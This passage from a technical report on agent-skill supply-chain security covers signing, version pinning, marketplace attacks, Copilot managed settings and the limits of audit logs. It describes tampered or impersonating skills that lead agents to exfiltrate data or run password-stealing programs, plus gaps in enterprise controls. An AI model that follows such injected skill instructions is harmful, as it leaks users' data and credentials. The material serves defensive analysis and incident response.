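2. The publisher signs the list with the private key and stores the result in the skill's folder as `skill.oms.sig`.
3. The user runs a verification program, which checks the certificate and then the signature on the list.
4. The program hashes the user's copy of each file and compares the results with the list.

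If an attacker changes one character of total.py, step 3 still succeeds because the list is unchanged, but step 4 fails. If they also update the list to match, step 3 fails, because only the publisher has the private key needed to sign the new list.

In strict mode, the program also rejects any file that isn't on the list. NVIDIA recommends strict mode for production, but the sample commands in its announcement and catalogue include an option that ignores unlisted files. A user who copied those commands wouldn't notice an extra file in the scripts folder. The extra file can do harm even if every signed file is intact, because programs often load files from their own folder by name.

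The certificate is another weak point. NVIDIA tells users to download it from the GitHub repository that holds the skills. An attacker who took over that repository could replace the skill, the signature and the certificate together, and the signature check would still pass for anyone who then downloaded all three. Users can guard against this by keeping a certificate from an earlier download or by comparing the new one with a copy from another source.

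### What NVIDIA checks before signing

Each skill starts in the repository of the product team that owns it. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes the steps before release:

1. Software checks the skill's header and licence and runs NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner.
2. A second check looks for overlap with skills already in the catalogue.
3. Agents attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox with and without the skill, and a report called BENCHMARK.md records the difference.
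4. The author completes a skill card, which a reviewer checks.
5. NVIDIA signs the folder.

The third step is the comparison that SELM's utility score lacked. NVIDIA considers a skill unready for release if it doesn't improve an agent's results.

The security checks are less thorough than the signature may suggest. The announcement says publishing "can include" human review, so a person may not have read every signed skill in full. Teams may also release a skill with a high-risk finding if they record why they accepted it. NVIDIA's *Release Checklist* tells teams to sign the exact folder that passed review, but the release scan examines a copy that leaves out some supporting folders. The signature covers those folders too, so some signed files may never have gone through the release scan.

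NVIDIA also calls the first step deterministic, which suggests that it uses SkillSpector's fixed rules without a language model. Those rules alone caught only about half of the malicious skills in the test by Yang and colleagues.

The skill card, `skill-card.md`, explains the skill to people deciding whether to use it. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* asks for the owner, licence, intended users, region of use, dependencies, output and version, along with known risks and a way to reduce each one. The risks should be specific enough to act on, so the expense skill's card should say "may add dollars to euros, so check the currency column before using the total" rather than "may make mistakes". A reviewer should be able to understand the skill's purpose, owner, output and risks from the card before opening any code.

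Because the signature covers the card, a user can tell whether anyone has changed it since release. The card can still be wrong, since an author may overlook a risk and an agent may have written the draft. NVIDIA offers a skill that agents can use to draft a card from the files of the skill it describes, but warns teams not to use it in place of legal, safety or owner review.

### Who verifies the signature

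NVIDIA leaves verification to users and to companies' automated build checks. It names no agent that checks `skill.oms.sig` before loading a skill. Its quick-start instructions use an installer from the web-hosting company Vercel, and the installer's manual, Vercel's *skills*, described no signature check in June 2026. Someone who follows those instructions therefore gets a signed skill but needs a separate command to find out whether the signature is valid.

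A successful check also doesn't cover later edits. If Hermes's background review added a line to a signed skill the next day, Hermes would load the edited file as usual, and only another check would detect the change. A company could run the verification program at the start of every session and disable any skill that fails.

### Pins and source records in gh skill

On 16 April 2026, GitHub (2026) launched a preview of `gh skill`, a command for finding, installing and updating skills. It relies on git, the version-control system that GitHub repositories use. Git offers several ways to identify a version:

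- A tag is a label, such as v1.2, that the repository's owner attaches to a version. The owner can normally move it to a different version later.
- A commit hash identifies one snapshot of the whole repository, together with its history.
- A tree hash identifies the contents of one folder.

GitHub's *gh skill install* lets a user pin a skill to a tag or a commit hash. If the user names no version, the command installs the latest tagged release, or the newest files on the default branch if the repository has no release. It then writes the source repository, the version and the folder's tree hash into the header of SKILL.md.

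To find updates, the command compares the recorded tree hash with the folder's current hash on GitHub. This detects a change even if the author forgot to raise the version number, and it ignores changes to other skills in the same repository. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the command asks before updating unless the user has chosen to update everything without prompts, and it skips pinned skills with a notice.

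This comparison doesn't detect changes on the user's own computer. The command reads the hash from SKILL.md instead of computing it from the installed files, so an edited script can go unnoticed. Hermes, which keeps its hashes in a separate lock file, does detect such edits. GitHub put the record in SKILL.md so it would stay with the skill when people copy it between projects, but anyone who can edit the file can also change the record.

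`gh skill` also conflicts with NVIDIA's signatures, because it writes to SKILL.md, a signed file, during installation. NVIDIA tells users to verify the final installed folder, so verification should fail even if nobody has tampered with the skill. A user who wanted to install with `gh skill` and check the signature would have to verify an unmodified download first.

GitHub doesn't verify the skills themselves. GitHub warns that they may contain prompt injections or malicious scripts and recommends reading them before installation.

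### One added line

Suppose a company reviews and approves version 1.2 of the expense skill. A week later, the author adds one line to SKILL.md instructing the agent to upload each finished summary to the author's server. The author leaves the version number at 1.2 and moves the v1.2 tag to the new files.

| How the company fixes the version | Employee who already has the skill | Employee who installs it now |
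| --- | --- | --- |
| No pin | Gets the new line at the next update | Gets the new line |
| Pin to the tag v1.2 | Keeps the reviewed files until reinstalling | Gets the new line |
| Pin to the reviewed commit's hash | Keeps the reviewed files | Gets the reviewed files, or an error if they are no longer available |

With the tag, two colleagues can have different instructions under the same version number. An honest author who called the new version 1.3 would have avoided this, but the company can't rely on authors to do that.

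GitHub's immutable releases solve the moved-tag problem, because nobody can change a release after publication. They protect only releases that already exist. If someone takes over the repository, users who pin to a tag are "fully protected", according to GitHub, but the attacker could still publish version 1.3, and anyone who installed the skill without a pin would get it.

The author's signature wouldn't help the company here either, because the author would also sign the new files and both versions would pass verification. It would be better for the company to sign the folder after its review with its own key, which OMS supports. A check that accepted only the company's signature would reject the folder with the added line, whatever version number the author gave it.

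### Orca's tests on a skills marketplace

Orca Security, a company that sells security software, reports four weaknesses in a prominent marketplace that it doesn't name:

- Anyone could raise a skill's install count by sending plain web requests, without logging in.
- The marketplace scanned a skill when it was first listed and again only when it became popular.
- Installing a skill silently replaced any installed skill with the same name, even one from another source.
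- The update command refreshed all installed skills at once, with no way to review the changes or pin a version.

In one test, Orca Security listed a harmless skill on the marketplace, waited for it to pass the scan, and then added harmful instructions. It also inflated the install count to several thousand. People installed the changed skill while the marketplace still showed the clean result. In another test, a harmless-looking skill made the agent install a second one, which replaced a popular skill from the marketplace's operator. Orca reports that its test code ran on real users' machines and sent back their network addresses and computer names.

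A company that approved skills by name alone would have missed the replacement, because the new skill had the approved name. Restricting employees to approved marketplaces wouldn't have helped either if this marketplace was among them.

The marketplace in Orca's report is probably skills.sh, which Vercel runs. Mintlify's documentation for Vercel's installer describes the same kind of web request for counting installs, and skills.sh shows results from several scanners. However, some details don't match Orca's report. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* describes an AI review that reruns whenever a skill's content hash changes, and the installer's June 2026 manual includes a command for updating a single skill. Orca's report is undated, so it may describe an earlier version of the service. The AI review may also be separate from the scans that Orca tested.

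Orca reports no fixes, but Vercel's installer gained relevant features in late 2026. Releasebot's *skills Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists pinning to a commit hash on 6 September, a lock file with verifiable hashes on 10 November, and a record of the exact installed commit on 16 November. Users who notice a name clash in time can now also avoid it by installing the skill under a different name. The release notes don't link these changes to Orca's findings, and they list no warning before one skill replaces another.

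Any open marketplace still has to deal with inflated install counts. Vercel saw people trying to inflate their counts within days of launching skills.sh. It now uses an AI agent to look for suspicious patterns, such as installs spread evenly around the clock. A person confirms each case before Vercel reduces a count or excludes a skill.

### A campaign that changed skills after listing

An attacker on skills.sh used a similar method in July 2026, in the campaign with 1.7 million installations mentioned in the previous section. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the timeline; it also comes from a security vendor.

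On 5 July, skills.sh listed exact copies of the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under an organisation name that resembled the real one. The copies were harmless at first and began to collect installs. On 11 July, the attacker added setup instructions that made agents download and run a program for stealing passwords and keys. The skills reached eighth place on the trending list that day. Vercel and GitHub removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

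The 1.7 million figure is the total number of installs across several related skills, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people were affected. Vercel's repeated AI review either didn't run after the change or didn't detect the danger, since the skills were still trending when Zenity found them on 1 August.

If the real Paperclip project had signed its skills, the copies of 5 July could have passed verification, because a copied signature still matches identical files. The changed copies of 11 July would have failed. The attacker could have deleted the signature, so signing protects users only if they reject unsigned skills.

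An employee who pinned one of the skills on 8 July would have kept harmless instructions, but pinning it on 12 July would have kept the harmful ones. Another possible precaution is to wait before adopting a new version. The same attacker published two harmful packages on PyPI, a registry for Python software, and researchers found one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Waiting one day would have avoided both packages, but avoiding the skills would have required waiting about three weeks.

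### Missed fixes and outside text

An outdated skill can also pass verification. When NVIDIA fixes a flaw and publishes a new version, the old files still match their signature. The version on the skill card helps only if the user knows which version is current.

A pinned copy of a flawed skill stays vulnerable even after the author publishes a fix, so a company that pins skills needs someone to watch for new releases, read what changed and update the pin. That takes time for every skill, which is a good reason to keep the library small.

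The Hacker News points out that text the agent fetches while it works can change after the review, and neither a signature nor a pin covers that text. The password stealer in the Paperclip campaign came from the attacker's server, so the attacker could replace it without touching the skill. A company can copy a page into the skill's references folder, where the signature and hash will cover it, but someone then has to keep the copy up to date. A copy doesn't work for live data such as exchange rates, so the company can instead let the sandbox reach only the rate provider's address and have the script accept only numbers.

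## GitHub Copilot's managed settings: who can enable or disable a skill

Signatures and pins protect a company only if its employees use the versions it has checked, and an employee can usually install something else. During 2026, GitHub gave companies central settings to control which plugins its agent, Copilot, may use. A plugin can contain skills, so these settings also control many skills. Until November, however, they did not cover skills that someone had copied into a folder without a plugin.

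### From supplying plugins to restricting them

In May, GitHub let enterprise administrators distribute plugins to Copilot CLI, the terminal version of the agent. An administrator lists the plugins in a settings file, and Copilot can install them when an employee signs in. In June, GitHub (2026) extended this to the code editor VS Code. New employees could then get the company's skills without setup, but they could still add others.

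The next setting, `strictKnownMarketplaces`, lets an administrator restrict Copilot to installing plugins from a list of marketplaces. GitHub introduced it as a preview in June. The setting also turns off Copilot's built-in marketplaces, and an empty list blocks all marketplaces.

These controls left preview in July. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* describes a single file, kept in a private repository, that overrides employees' own settings. Git records every change to the file, and colleagues can review a change before it takes effect. GitHub then extended the file to the Copilot desktop app and to the cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers.

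An administrator can also decide whether plugins from a particular marketplace update automatically, which involves the same trade-off as pinning a skill.

### A SKILL.md outside any plugin

A marketplace allowlist checks plugins when someone installs them, but a repository can also contain a skill as ordinary files, without a plugin or installation. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot code review, which comments on proposed code changes, reads such skills from a folder inside the repository. A developer can add a SKILL.md to that folder without using a marketplace, so the allowlist doesn't check it.

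This gap almost certainly existed until November, although GitHub's announcements don't describe it that way. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that on 16 November GitHub announced a setting to close it, `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`. The setting blocks standalone skills, custom agents, hooks, MCP servers and executable extensions added by users and projects. An administrator can apply it to all five types or only some.

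The new setting doesn't restrict where plugins come from, so a developer could put the blocked skill in a plugin and publish it in their own marketplace. Blocking both routes requires using both settings.

| Marketplace allowlist | Plugin-only setting | Loose SKILL.md in a repository | Plugin from an unlisted marketplace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | Can load | Can be installed |
| On | Off | Can load | Blocked |
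| Off | On | Blocked | Can be installed |
| On | On | Blocked | Blocked |

The plugin-only setting is off by default, so the gap remains at any company that hasn't turned it on. Administrators should also test the setting before relying on it, because GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* reference didn't list it in late November. A simple test is to put a harmless SKILL.md in a repository and give each Copilot product a task that calls for it. The test should include code review, which the reference doesn't list as a supported client.

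KBY Technologies recommends turning the setting on for MCP servers and executable extensions first, and leaving skills and hooks open until the company knows how its teams use them. That order avoids disrupting work, but KBY underrates the risk of skills and hooks, which can also run commands on the employee's computer. A company that already has a list of its teams' skills has little reason to delay turning the setting on for skills.

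Neither setting examines what a skill does. If an approved marketplace lists a harmful skill, both settings let it through.

### Which setting wins

GitHub gives an administrator's plugin setting precedence over a repository's defaults and an employee's own setting. For example, if an administrator disables `expense-tools`, a plugin in the company's own marketplace, it stays disabled even if a repository's defaults enable it and an employee has turned it on. If the administrator requires the plugin, an employee can't turn it off.

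If the administrator hasn't set a value, the choice is left to the repository and the employee, and GitHub's reference doesn't rank one above the other. Agent Skills' developer guide gives a project's skill precedence over a user's skill with the same name. An administrator who cares about the result should therefore set a value.

The administrator's own settings can also conflict, because they can reach a computer through three channels: mobile device management (MDM), which is software that companies use to configure employees' computers; GitHub's server; and a file on the computer itself. In July, GitHub (2026) ranked the channels in that order and specified that the highest one with any settings "wins outright". GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* put the user's own settings below all three.

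This rule can override a block without warning. Suppose the company uses MDM only to set a default model, and uses the server file to disable `expense-tools`. Under the July rule, a computer with the MDM setting ignores the whole server file, including the block.

GitHub has since made exceptions for some settings. By late November, a rule forbidding a particular command or file applied whichever channel it came from. GitHub's reference lists no such exception for disabling a plugin, so a company should keep its plugin settings in one channel or repeat them in every channel it uses.

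In August, GitHub (2026) let enterprises mark certain settings as overridable by teams. If a team's file has its own list of marketplaces, that list replaces the enterprise's. Otherwise, the enterprise's list still applies.

When an employee belongs to several teams, Copilot uses the least restrictive value of each setting. If the finance team blocks every marketplace and the data team allows one, an analyst in both can presumably install plugins from the one the data team allows, even while working on financial records. If finance needs a firm limit, the company shouldn't make that setting overridable.

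All these rules apply to whole plugins, so an administrator who disables a ten-skill plugin because one skill is faulty also loses the other nine. Putting each important skill in its own plugin avoids this but leaves a longer list to maintain.

The switch also matches a plugin by its name and marketplace. Disabling `expense-tools` from one marketplace doesn't disable a copy from another, or the same files under a new name. Near-copies are common in public registries, so a list of approved sources is safer than a list of banned plugins.

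### Five meanings of "disabled"

The word "disabled" can mean at least five things when applied to a skill. Under most of these meanings there is still some way to run the skill, which an administrator may not realize.

| Meaning | What it prevents | What can still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not installable | New installations through the blocked route | Existing copies keep working |
| Hidden from the model | The model doesn't see the skill's name and description | The agent may find the files while searching a folder |
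| Callable only by the user | The model can't choose the skill by itself | The skill runs when a user types its name |
| Refused on load | The product won't load the skill for the model or the user | The agent may still run the skill's script as an ordinary command |
| Deleted | Use of the copy in that folder | Other copies remain, and open sessions may contain its text |

Allowing only the user to call a skill is a suitable restriction for legitimate but risky skills, such as one that deploys software to the live server. It is unsuitable for malicious skills because the user may not know about the danger.

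Borah (2026) points out in *5 Claude Agent Skills Risks Every CISO Should Know*, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, that some skills contain commands that run while the skill loads, before the model reads it. The model has no chance to stop them, and a product that refuses a malicious skill only after loading it would also be too late.

Copilot's marketplace allowlist prevents users from installing plugins from unlisted marketplaces. The effect of its switch for individual plugins is less clear. GitHub's reference describes a disabled plugin as blocked, and Techzine's *VS Code 1.124* reports that blocked plugins stay visible in VS Code but appear as disabled. Neither description makes clear whether the agent could still open the plugin's files on disk.

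An administrator can find out with a harmless skill that tells the agent to include an unusual word in its answer. After disabling the plugin, the administrator makes three requests in new sessions:

1. Ask for the kind of task the skill describes, without naming the skill.
2. Call the skill by name.
3. Give the agent the path to SKILL.md and ask it to follow the file.

If the word appears only after the third request, the switch stops the skill from loading but leaves its files readable. File permissions or a sandbox would then have to block access to those files.

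The person who controls the switch also differs between products. The table compares Copilot with Hermes Agent and ClawHub.

| | GitHub Copilot | Hermes Agent | ClawHub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who usually decides | The enterprise's administrator | The user of that computer | The registry's operator |
| What the switch controls | A plugin or a marketplace | A skill, or all the skills in a repository | A public listing |
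| Automatic block | None based on a skill's content | Hides and refuses a repository's skill if a scan rates it dangerous | Blocks downloads of skills rated malicious |
| Effect on copies already installed | Disables the plugin on clients that receive the setting | Archiving takes the skill out of use on that computer | None |

ClawHub can protect many future users at once, but it can't disable a skill already copied to someone's computer. A Copilot administrator can disable installed plugins, but only in products that apply the company's settings. A company whose employees use several agents needs a separate way to disable skills in each one.

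### Withdrawing a skill at 10:00

Suppose the company learns one morning that the expense skill has been uploading finished summaries to its author's server. At 10:00 an administrator disables the plugin in the server file and saves the change to the repository's default branch.

Copilot downloads the company's settings when an employee signs in and refreshes them every hour. If the company disables a skill's plugin at 10:00, a client that last refreshed at 9:15 should disable it at about 10:15, while one that refreshed at 9:59 may keep it until about 10:59. With 300 running clients whose refresh times are spread evenly over the hour, about 150 will still have the skill at 10:30.

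Restarting Copilot may not be enough to apply new managed settings. GitHub said in its July announcement that they would apply immediately after a restart, but its later reference describes a one-hour cache in Copilot CLI and the desktop app, and an optional setting to skip it at startup. Without that setting, a restarted client might reuse the old policy. Signing out and back in is safer, because GitHub says clients download the settings again at every sign-in.

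A laptop without a connection to GitHub may keep the plugin past eleven o'clock, because Copilot CLI and the app can fall back on an older saved policy if a download fails. The optional setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` prevents this fallback at startup, but employees then need a network connection to start work, and VS Code blocks Copilot's features until the download succeeds. The setting helps only if clients received it before the emergency, and it doesn't speed up the refresh of a client that is already running.

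The administrator also has to deal with several things that the new setting doesn't reach, or reaches too late.

| What may remain | Why | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers with MDM settings | They may ignore the server file | Make the same change through MDM |
| Cloud tasks that began before 10:00 | The cloud agent applies new settings at its next task | Stop the tasks and start them again |
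| Open sessions | The skill's instructions are already in the model's context | End the sessions and start new ones |
| Copies on disk | Disabling a plugin doesn't remove loose copies of its skills | Find and delete the copies, and turn on the plugin-only setting |
| Scheduled jobs | A job may start before its client refreshes | Pause the jobs that use the skill |
| Completed actions | A setting can't undo them | Find out what the skill sent, and limit the damage |

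Open sessions are easy to overlook because the plugin may already appear as disabled. If the model read the skill's instructions before then, it can keep following them for as long as they stay in the conversation, without loading the skill again. GitHub doesn't say that a policy change removes them. An employee who resumes an old conversation the next day may restore the instructions too.

Scheduled jobs can use the skill when nobody is watching. In November, GitHub (2026) let users of the Copilot app schedule automations to the minute, such as every weekday at 9:30. If the settings change after the app on one computer last refreshed at 9:45, a job at 10:30 could still run with the old ones. Pausing the job prevents this. It also prevents the agent from improvising unreviewed steps, which it may do if the job's instructions still call for the missing skill.

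Copies in repositories take the most work to remove. Deleting SKILL.md from the main branch leaves it in other branches and in copies developers already downloaded. A search by content hash finds only exact copies, so the administrator should also search for the skill's name, its author's web address and a distinctive sentence from its instructions.

Meanwhile, the administrator can block Copilot from contacting the author's server. This rule applies whichever channel delivers it, so it can also protect computers where the plugin change has no effect. However, it takes effect only after the hourly refresh, and in VS Code it covers only some types of session. Blocking the address in the company's firewall may work sooner.

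None of these steps brings back the summaries the skill has already uploaded. To find out whose they were, the company needs execution logs, which the next section covers. It may also have to change passwords and keys that the script could read, and tell the people whose expenses the skill disclosed.

A rehearsal would take little effort and expose most of these problems. The company can withdraw a harmless skill and measure how long it takes for every client to stop using it. That time is a better basis for an emergency plan than the hour given in GitHub's documentation.

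### Why an inventory has to come first

Nearly every step in withdrawing the skill depends on knowing where it is. In March 2026, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published the Agentic Skills Top 10. Borah links eight of the ten risks to examples. For each one, a company has to know something about its skills before it can respond.

| Number | Risk, as Borah describes it | What the company needs to know |
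| --- | --- | --- |
| AST01 | Malicious skills in public registries | Who installed the skill |
| AST02 | Files in a repository that run code on the computers of people who clone it | Which repositories employees use |
| AST03 | Skills that inherit all of the agent's access | Which passwords, keys and data each agent can reach |
| AST04 | Harmful instructions in ordinary language | Which skills a person has read |
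| AST06 | Skills that run outside a sandbox | Where each skill runs |
| AST08 | Commands that run while a skill loads | Which skills contain them |
| AST09 | Skills that nobody keeps track of | Which skills exist at all |
| AST10 | Copies that move between products and registries | Which copies are the same skill |

Some controls work without an inventory of skills. A marketplace allowlist blocks an unknown plugin whether or not anyone has recorded it, and a sandbox limits skills the company doesn't know about. Borah therefore overstates the case in arguing that every other control depends on an inventory. Borah also discusses inventories first, although OWASP places them under the ninth risk on its list.

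The argument is much stronger when a company withdraws a skill. Suppose 50 computers have the expense skill and the company knows about 40 of them. It could remove the skill from all 40 and report that the work is finished while the other ten keep uploading summaries, and its records would not show the mistake.

An inventory also makes the plugin-only setting easier to introduce, because the company can move useful skills into approved plugins before an administrator turns the setting on. Otherwise, the administrator will block skills that teams depend on and will learn which ones only from complaints.

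For each skill, the inventory should record:

- its name, version, source and content hash
- the plugin that contains it, if there is one
- the person responsible for it
- the computers, repositories and scheduled jobs that use it
- the data and keys it needs
- the date of its last review, and the hash of the files reviewed

GitHub's settings file lists what the company permits, not what is on each computer, so it can't replace this record. Borah notes that skills for Claude Code can arrive in a folder on a developer's computer without triggering a security alert. The company therefore has to search employees' computers and repositories as well as check its list of plugins.

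Agents that write their own skills make the search harder. If 200 employees each have an agent that saves one skill a week, the company gains more than 10,000 skills in a year, too many to list by hand. An automatic search can record new files and changed hashes every day, so a person can concentrate on the skills that several employees share or that have access to sensitive data. Requiring approval before an agent saves a skill, which Hermes supports, would also slow the growth.

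### Do strict lists push people to other agents?

A developer who needs a skill today may not wait two weeks for approval. If Copilot blocks the skill, the developer can use it in another agent, perhaps with a personal account. The company would then have no control over the skill and no record of it, which is worse than allowing it in Copilot.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Borah reports that employees put agents on company computers without their employer's controls, and cites more than 53,000 exposed agents that security teams couldn't see. These numbers show that unmanaged agents are common, but not that allowlists cause them. Employees also install such agents at companies with no restrictions, because they like them. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar teams with and without an allowlist, or the same teams before and after one.

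Developers can avoid the server file's settings by signing in with a personal account, because the file applies only to people whose Copilot licence comes from the company. Settings delivered through MDM apply however the developer signs in, which prevents this in Copilot CLI and VS Code on company computers. MDM settings don't affect agents from other companies, so to block those the employer has to control which programs employees can install.

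GitHub recommends trying managed settings on a small group of devices first, and a company can use that trial to learn whether the objection applies to its own staff. It could record the number of requests for blocked skills, the time each approval takes, and the number of other agents on those computers before and after. If the number of other agents rises in the trial group without a similar rise among other employees, the company would have a good reason to change the rules before extending them.

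Approval time probably matters more than the number of skills on the list. If a reviewer can approve a simple skill the same day, a developer has little to gain by bypassing review. Reviews can be quick for skills that contain only instructions and use no sensitive data, and slower for those with scripts or network access. Developers also need somewhere to try an unapproved skill, such as a separate machine with no company data on it. If the skill is useful, they can submit it for review with the results.

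## GitLab's agent audit trail: what execution logs can and cannot show

Execution logs could show whose summaries the expense skill uploaded before the company disabled it, but in many companies these logs are scattered across several agents or don't exist. In October 2026, GitLab, which hosts code and development tools, had a beta of its AI Governance Dashboard, which is meant to fix this. The dashboard gathers records from GitLab's own agents and from Claude Code, Cursor and Codex in one place.

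### What the dashboard collects

The front page counts the agents that ran, their sessions and their tool calls over the past 7 or 30 days. For a session on the Duo Agent Platform, where GitLab's own agents run, an auditor can see the developer's prompt, the tools and MCP servers the agent used, the model, and the project it changed. The auditor can download what GitLab describes as an immutable copy of the session. GitLab can also stream the events to a SIEM (security information and event management system), where security teams collect and search logs from many programs.

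Agents on developers' own computers need a setup command before GitLab can log their sessions. The command installs hooks in Claude Code and can also add a background job that sends Cursor and Codex sessions every 30 minutes. According to GitLab's development notes, release 19.4 covers only GitLab's own agents, and support for outside agents is planned for 19.5. GitLab's announcement describes prompts and downloadable copies only for its own agents' sessions, so administrators may want to check how much detail they receive from outside agents.

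GitLab doesn't store its own agents' events until someone turns storage on, according to GitLab's *Audit AI events*. Events can be streamed without storage, but a company that has set up neither will find no record after an incident. Even with storage on, some automated flows keep only metadata, such as timing and tool names. The author field contains a service account by default, and the employee who started the session appears in the event's details, so searching the author field for the employee's name would miss the session.

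### Whether loading a skill is an event

As of June 2026, GitLab's plan *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* listed eleven event types, covering the start and end of a session, exchanges with the user and the model, and tool calls. None covers loading a skill. The skill's text may still appear in the recorded model input, because the model has to read it, but an investigator would have to know what to search for.

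Claude Code does have such an event, named `skill_activated`. It exports its logs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records of a program's activity to a collector that the company chooses. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the event's fields, which include the skill's name, its source (for example, a plugin, the project or the user's own folder), and whether the user, the model or another skill called it. The event has no field for the skill's version or a content hash.

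A second event, `plugin_loaded`, gives the version that a plugin's author declared. Claude Code computes the event's `plugin_id_hash` field from the plugin's name and marketplace rather than its contents, so the hash stays the same when somebody changes the files.

By default, Claude Code's `skill_activated` event replaces the name of every user-defined or third-party skill with `custom_skill`, which hides the names of the skills a company has most reason to investigate. An administrator can restore the names by turning on tool-detail logging. Even without that setting, the events for requests to the model show the names of user-defined skills. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a similar placeholder in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work.

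Whether the event is logged also depends on how the skill was loaded. Anthropic associates the event with the skill tool and with commands the user types. If the model opened SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool, the log would presumably show only a file read.

According to Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry*, Copilot's export includes the skill's name in the record of a tool call, again without a version or hash. The export also records the commit of the repository the employee is working in. An auditor can use that commit to identify the text of a skill stored in the repository, unless the file had uncommitted edits, but not the text of a skill in the employee's home folder.

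Since July, Copilot code review has labelled comments that it generated using skills or context from MCP servers. The label shows developers that a comment may reflect more than the code. GitHub doesn't say whether the label names the skill, so it may not be enough to trace bad advice to a particular file.

Anthropic also gives companies on its Enterprise plan daily usage figures for each skill, usually a day late (*Get Skill Usage*, in Anthropic's documentation). The figures can show which employees use a skill, but a company can't reconstruct a session from them. Anthropic and OpenAI offer separate compliance exports. Before relying on one, a company can run a harmless test skill and check whether its name, text and version appear in the export.

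### A leak from a session with three skills

Suppose a company's firewall records that an analyst's laptop sent 4 MB to an unknown address at 14:07. The analyst had asked an agent for a chart of customer complaints by region. The session loaded three skills:

- `customer-export`, from a company plugin that an administrator installed
- `report-style`, which an agent wrote and saved in the project's repository
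- `chart-maker`, which the analyst copied from a public registry into a home folder

With Claude Code's default settings, all three would appear in the activation events as `custom_skill`. The source field would tell them apart, but only because each came from a different place.

The company needs to know which skill text was present, who enabled it, what ran, which credentials it used and what left the network. The table shows which of these details each product's log can provide. "No" means the documentation lists no such field.

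| What the company needs | GitLab's own agents | Claude Code | Copilot in VS Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names of the skills | No | Yes, with tool details on | Yes |
| Version or content hash of each skill | No | Plugin version only, if declared | No, but gives the repository's commit |
| Text of SKILL.md | Possibly, in the model's input | With full request logging on | With content capture on |
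| Who enabled the skill | No | Partly, for plugins | No |
| Commands the agent ran | In tool calls, unless the flow keeps only metadata | With tool details on | With content capture on |
| What a script did internally | No | No | No |
| Who ran the session | Yes | Yes, if signed in to a Claude account | For some session types, with identity capture on |
| Credentials a script used | No | No | No |
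| Data that left the network | No | No | No |

When a user installs a plugin, Claude Code records the installation and the signed-in user's identity. It later records whether a company policy, an administrator or a user enabled the plugin. `chart-maker` would have no installation event, because the analyst only copied a folder.

For the rows where every product has a "No", the company needs logs from other systems. The customer database may log which account read which records, and the firewall logs the destination and size of the upload. If the connection was encrypted, the firewall log can't show what was sent, so the company has to match the two logs by time and size. An upload of 4 MB three minutes after the analyst's account read about 4 MB of complaints would be strong evidence that the complaints were uploaded, though compression could make the sizes differ.

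### Why the last skill isn't necessarily the cause

Suppose the combined logs give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14:02 | The agent loads `customer-export` |
| 14:03 | The agent loads `report-style` |
| 14:04 | The analyst's account reads the complaints |
| 14:05 | The agent loads `chart-maker` |
| 14:06 | The agent runs `draw.py`, a script in `chart-maker` |
| 14:07 | The laptop sends 4 MB to the unknown address |

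Any of the three skills could have led to the upload, because the instructions of all three were probably still in the model's context. Claude Code's log records the name of the active skill with each request to the model, but "active" means only that the agent had called that skill. The log therefore can't confirm that `chart-maker`, the obvious suspect, caused the upload.

Several explanations fit the same sequence. `draw.py` might send its data to an online drawing service. `report-style` might contain an instruction to publish every finished report. One of the complaints might contain a prompt injection, or the analyst might have asked the agent earlier to send the file to a contractor. An auditor can't use the model's reasoning to tell which explanation is correct, because Claude Code always removes extended thinking from the logs.

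The quickest check is to search for the address. If it appears in the command the agent wrote, it probably came from the conversation, a skill or a complaint, and searching those texts may show which. If the command contains no address, the script probably supplied it. This search is often enough, but it fails if the script builds the address from pieces or downloads it, or if two skills contain the same address.

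### Replaying the session

The company tests the suspicion directly by replaying the session in a sandbox with the same model, host program, request and skills. It replaces the customer records with invented ones and redirects all network traffic to its own server, so that a repeated upload does no harm. It then runs the session 20 times with all three skills and 20 times without `chart-maker`. NVIDIA uses the same comparison to find out whether a skill helps, and the company uses it here to check for harm.

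Suppose the upload occurs in 18 of the 20 runs with `chart-maker` and 1 of the 20 without it. Fisher's exact test gives about a 1 in 17 million chance of a split at least this uneven if the skill made no difference. The skill raised the upload rate by 85 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 58 to 93.

The two rates can also be used to estimate how likely it is that the original leak depended on the skill. Out of 100 sessions with the skill, about 90 would make the upload. The rate without the skill is 5%, so at most 5 of those 90 would have made it anyway. The upload therefore depended on the skill in at least 85 of the 90, or 94%. Forty runs are too few to fix the rates precisely. Using the low end of the 95% interval for the rate with the skill, and the high end for the rate without it, lowers the figure to a little over 60%.

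This calculation assumes that the replays match the original session, and several things can break the match:

- **The skill's files.** Without a content hash in the log, the company may be testing a version that somebody edited after the leak.
- **The context.** If a complaint contained the prompt injection, replacing the complaints with invented ones removes it.
- **The outside world.** A website that gave the agent instructions on the day may return something else now, and a script may behave differently when it detects a sandbox.
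- **The comparison.** Without `chart-maker`, the agent may fail to draw a chart and never reach the step at which `report-style` would publish one.

To partly solve the last problem, the company can delete only the suspicious line instead of removing the whole skill, or replace the skill with a clean one that also draws charts.

The cause may also be a combination of skills. Suppose removing `report-style` also cuts the uploads to 2 in 20. Perhaps `report-style` has the agent save its data in a folder called "publish", and `draw.py` uploads whatever it finds there. Neither skill leaks customer data alone, so each could pass its own tests. Running all eight combinations of three skills 20 times each would take 160 runs, which is practical for a serious leak but not for every alert.

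The single upload without `chart-maker` is also worth investigating, because it means there is at least one other route. Even a perfect replay can't show intent, since a careless author who used an online drawing service would produce the same 18 uploads as a thief.

### Scripts, cut-off text and late records

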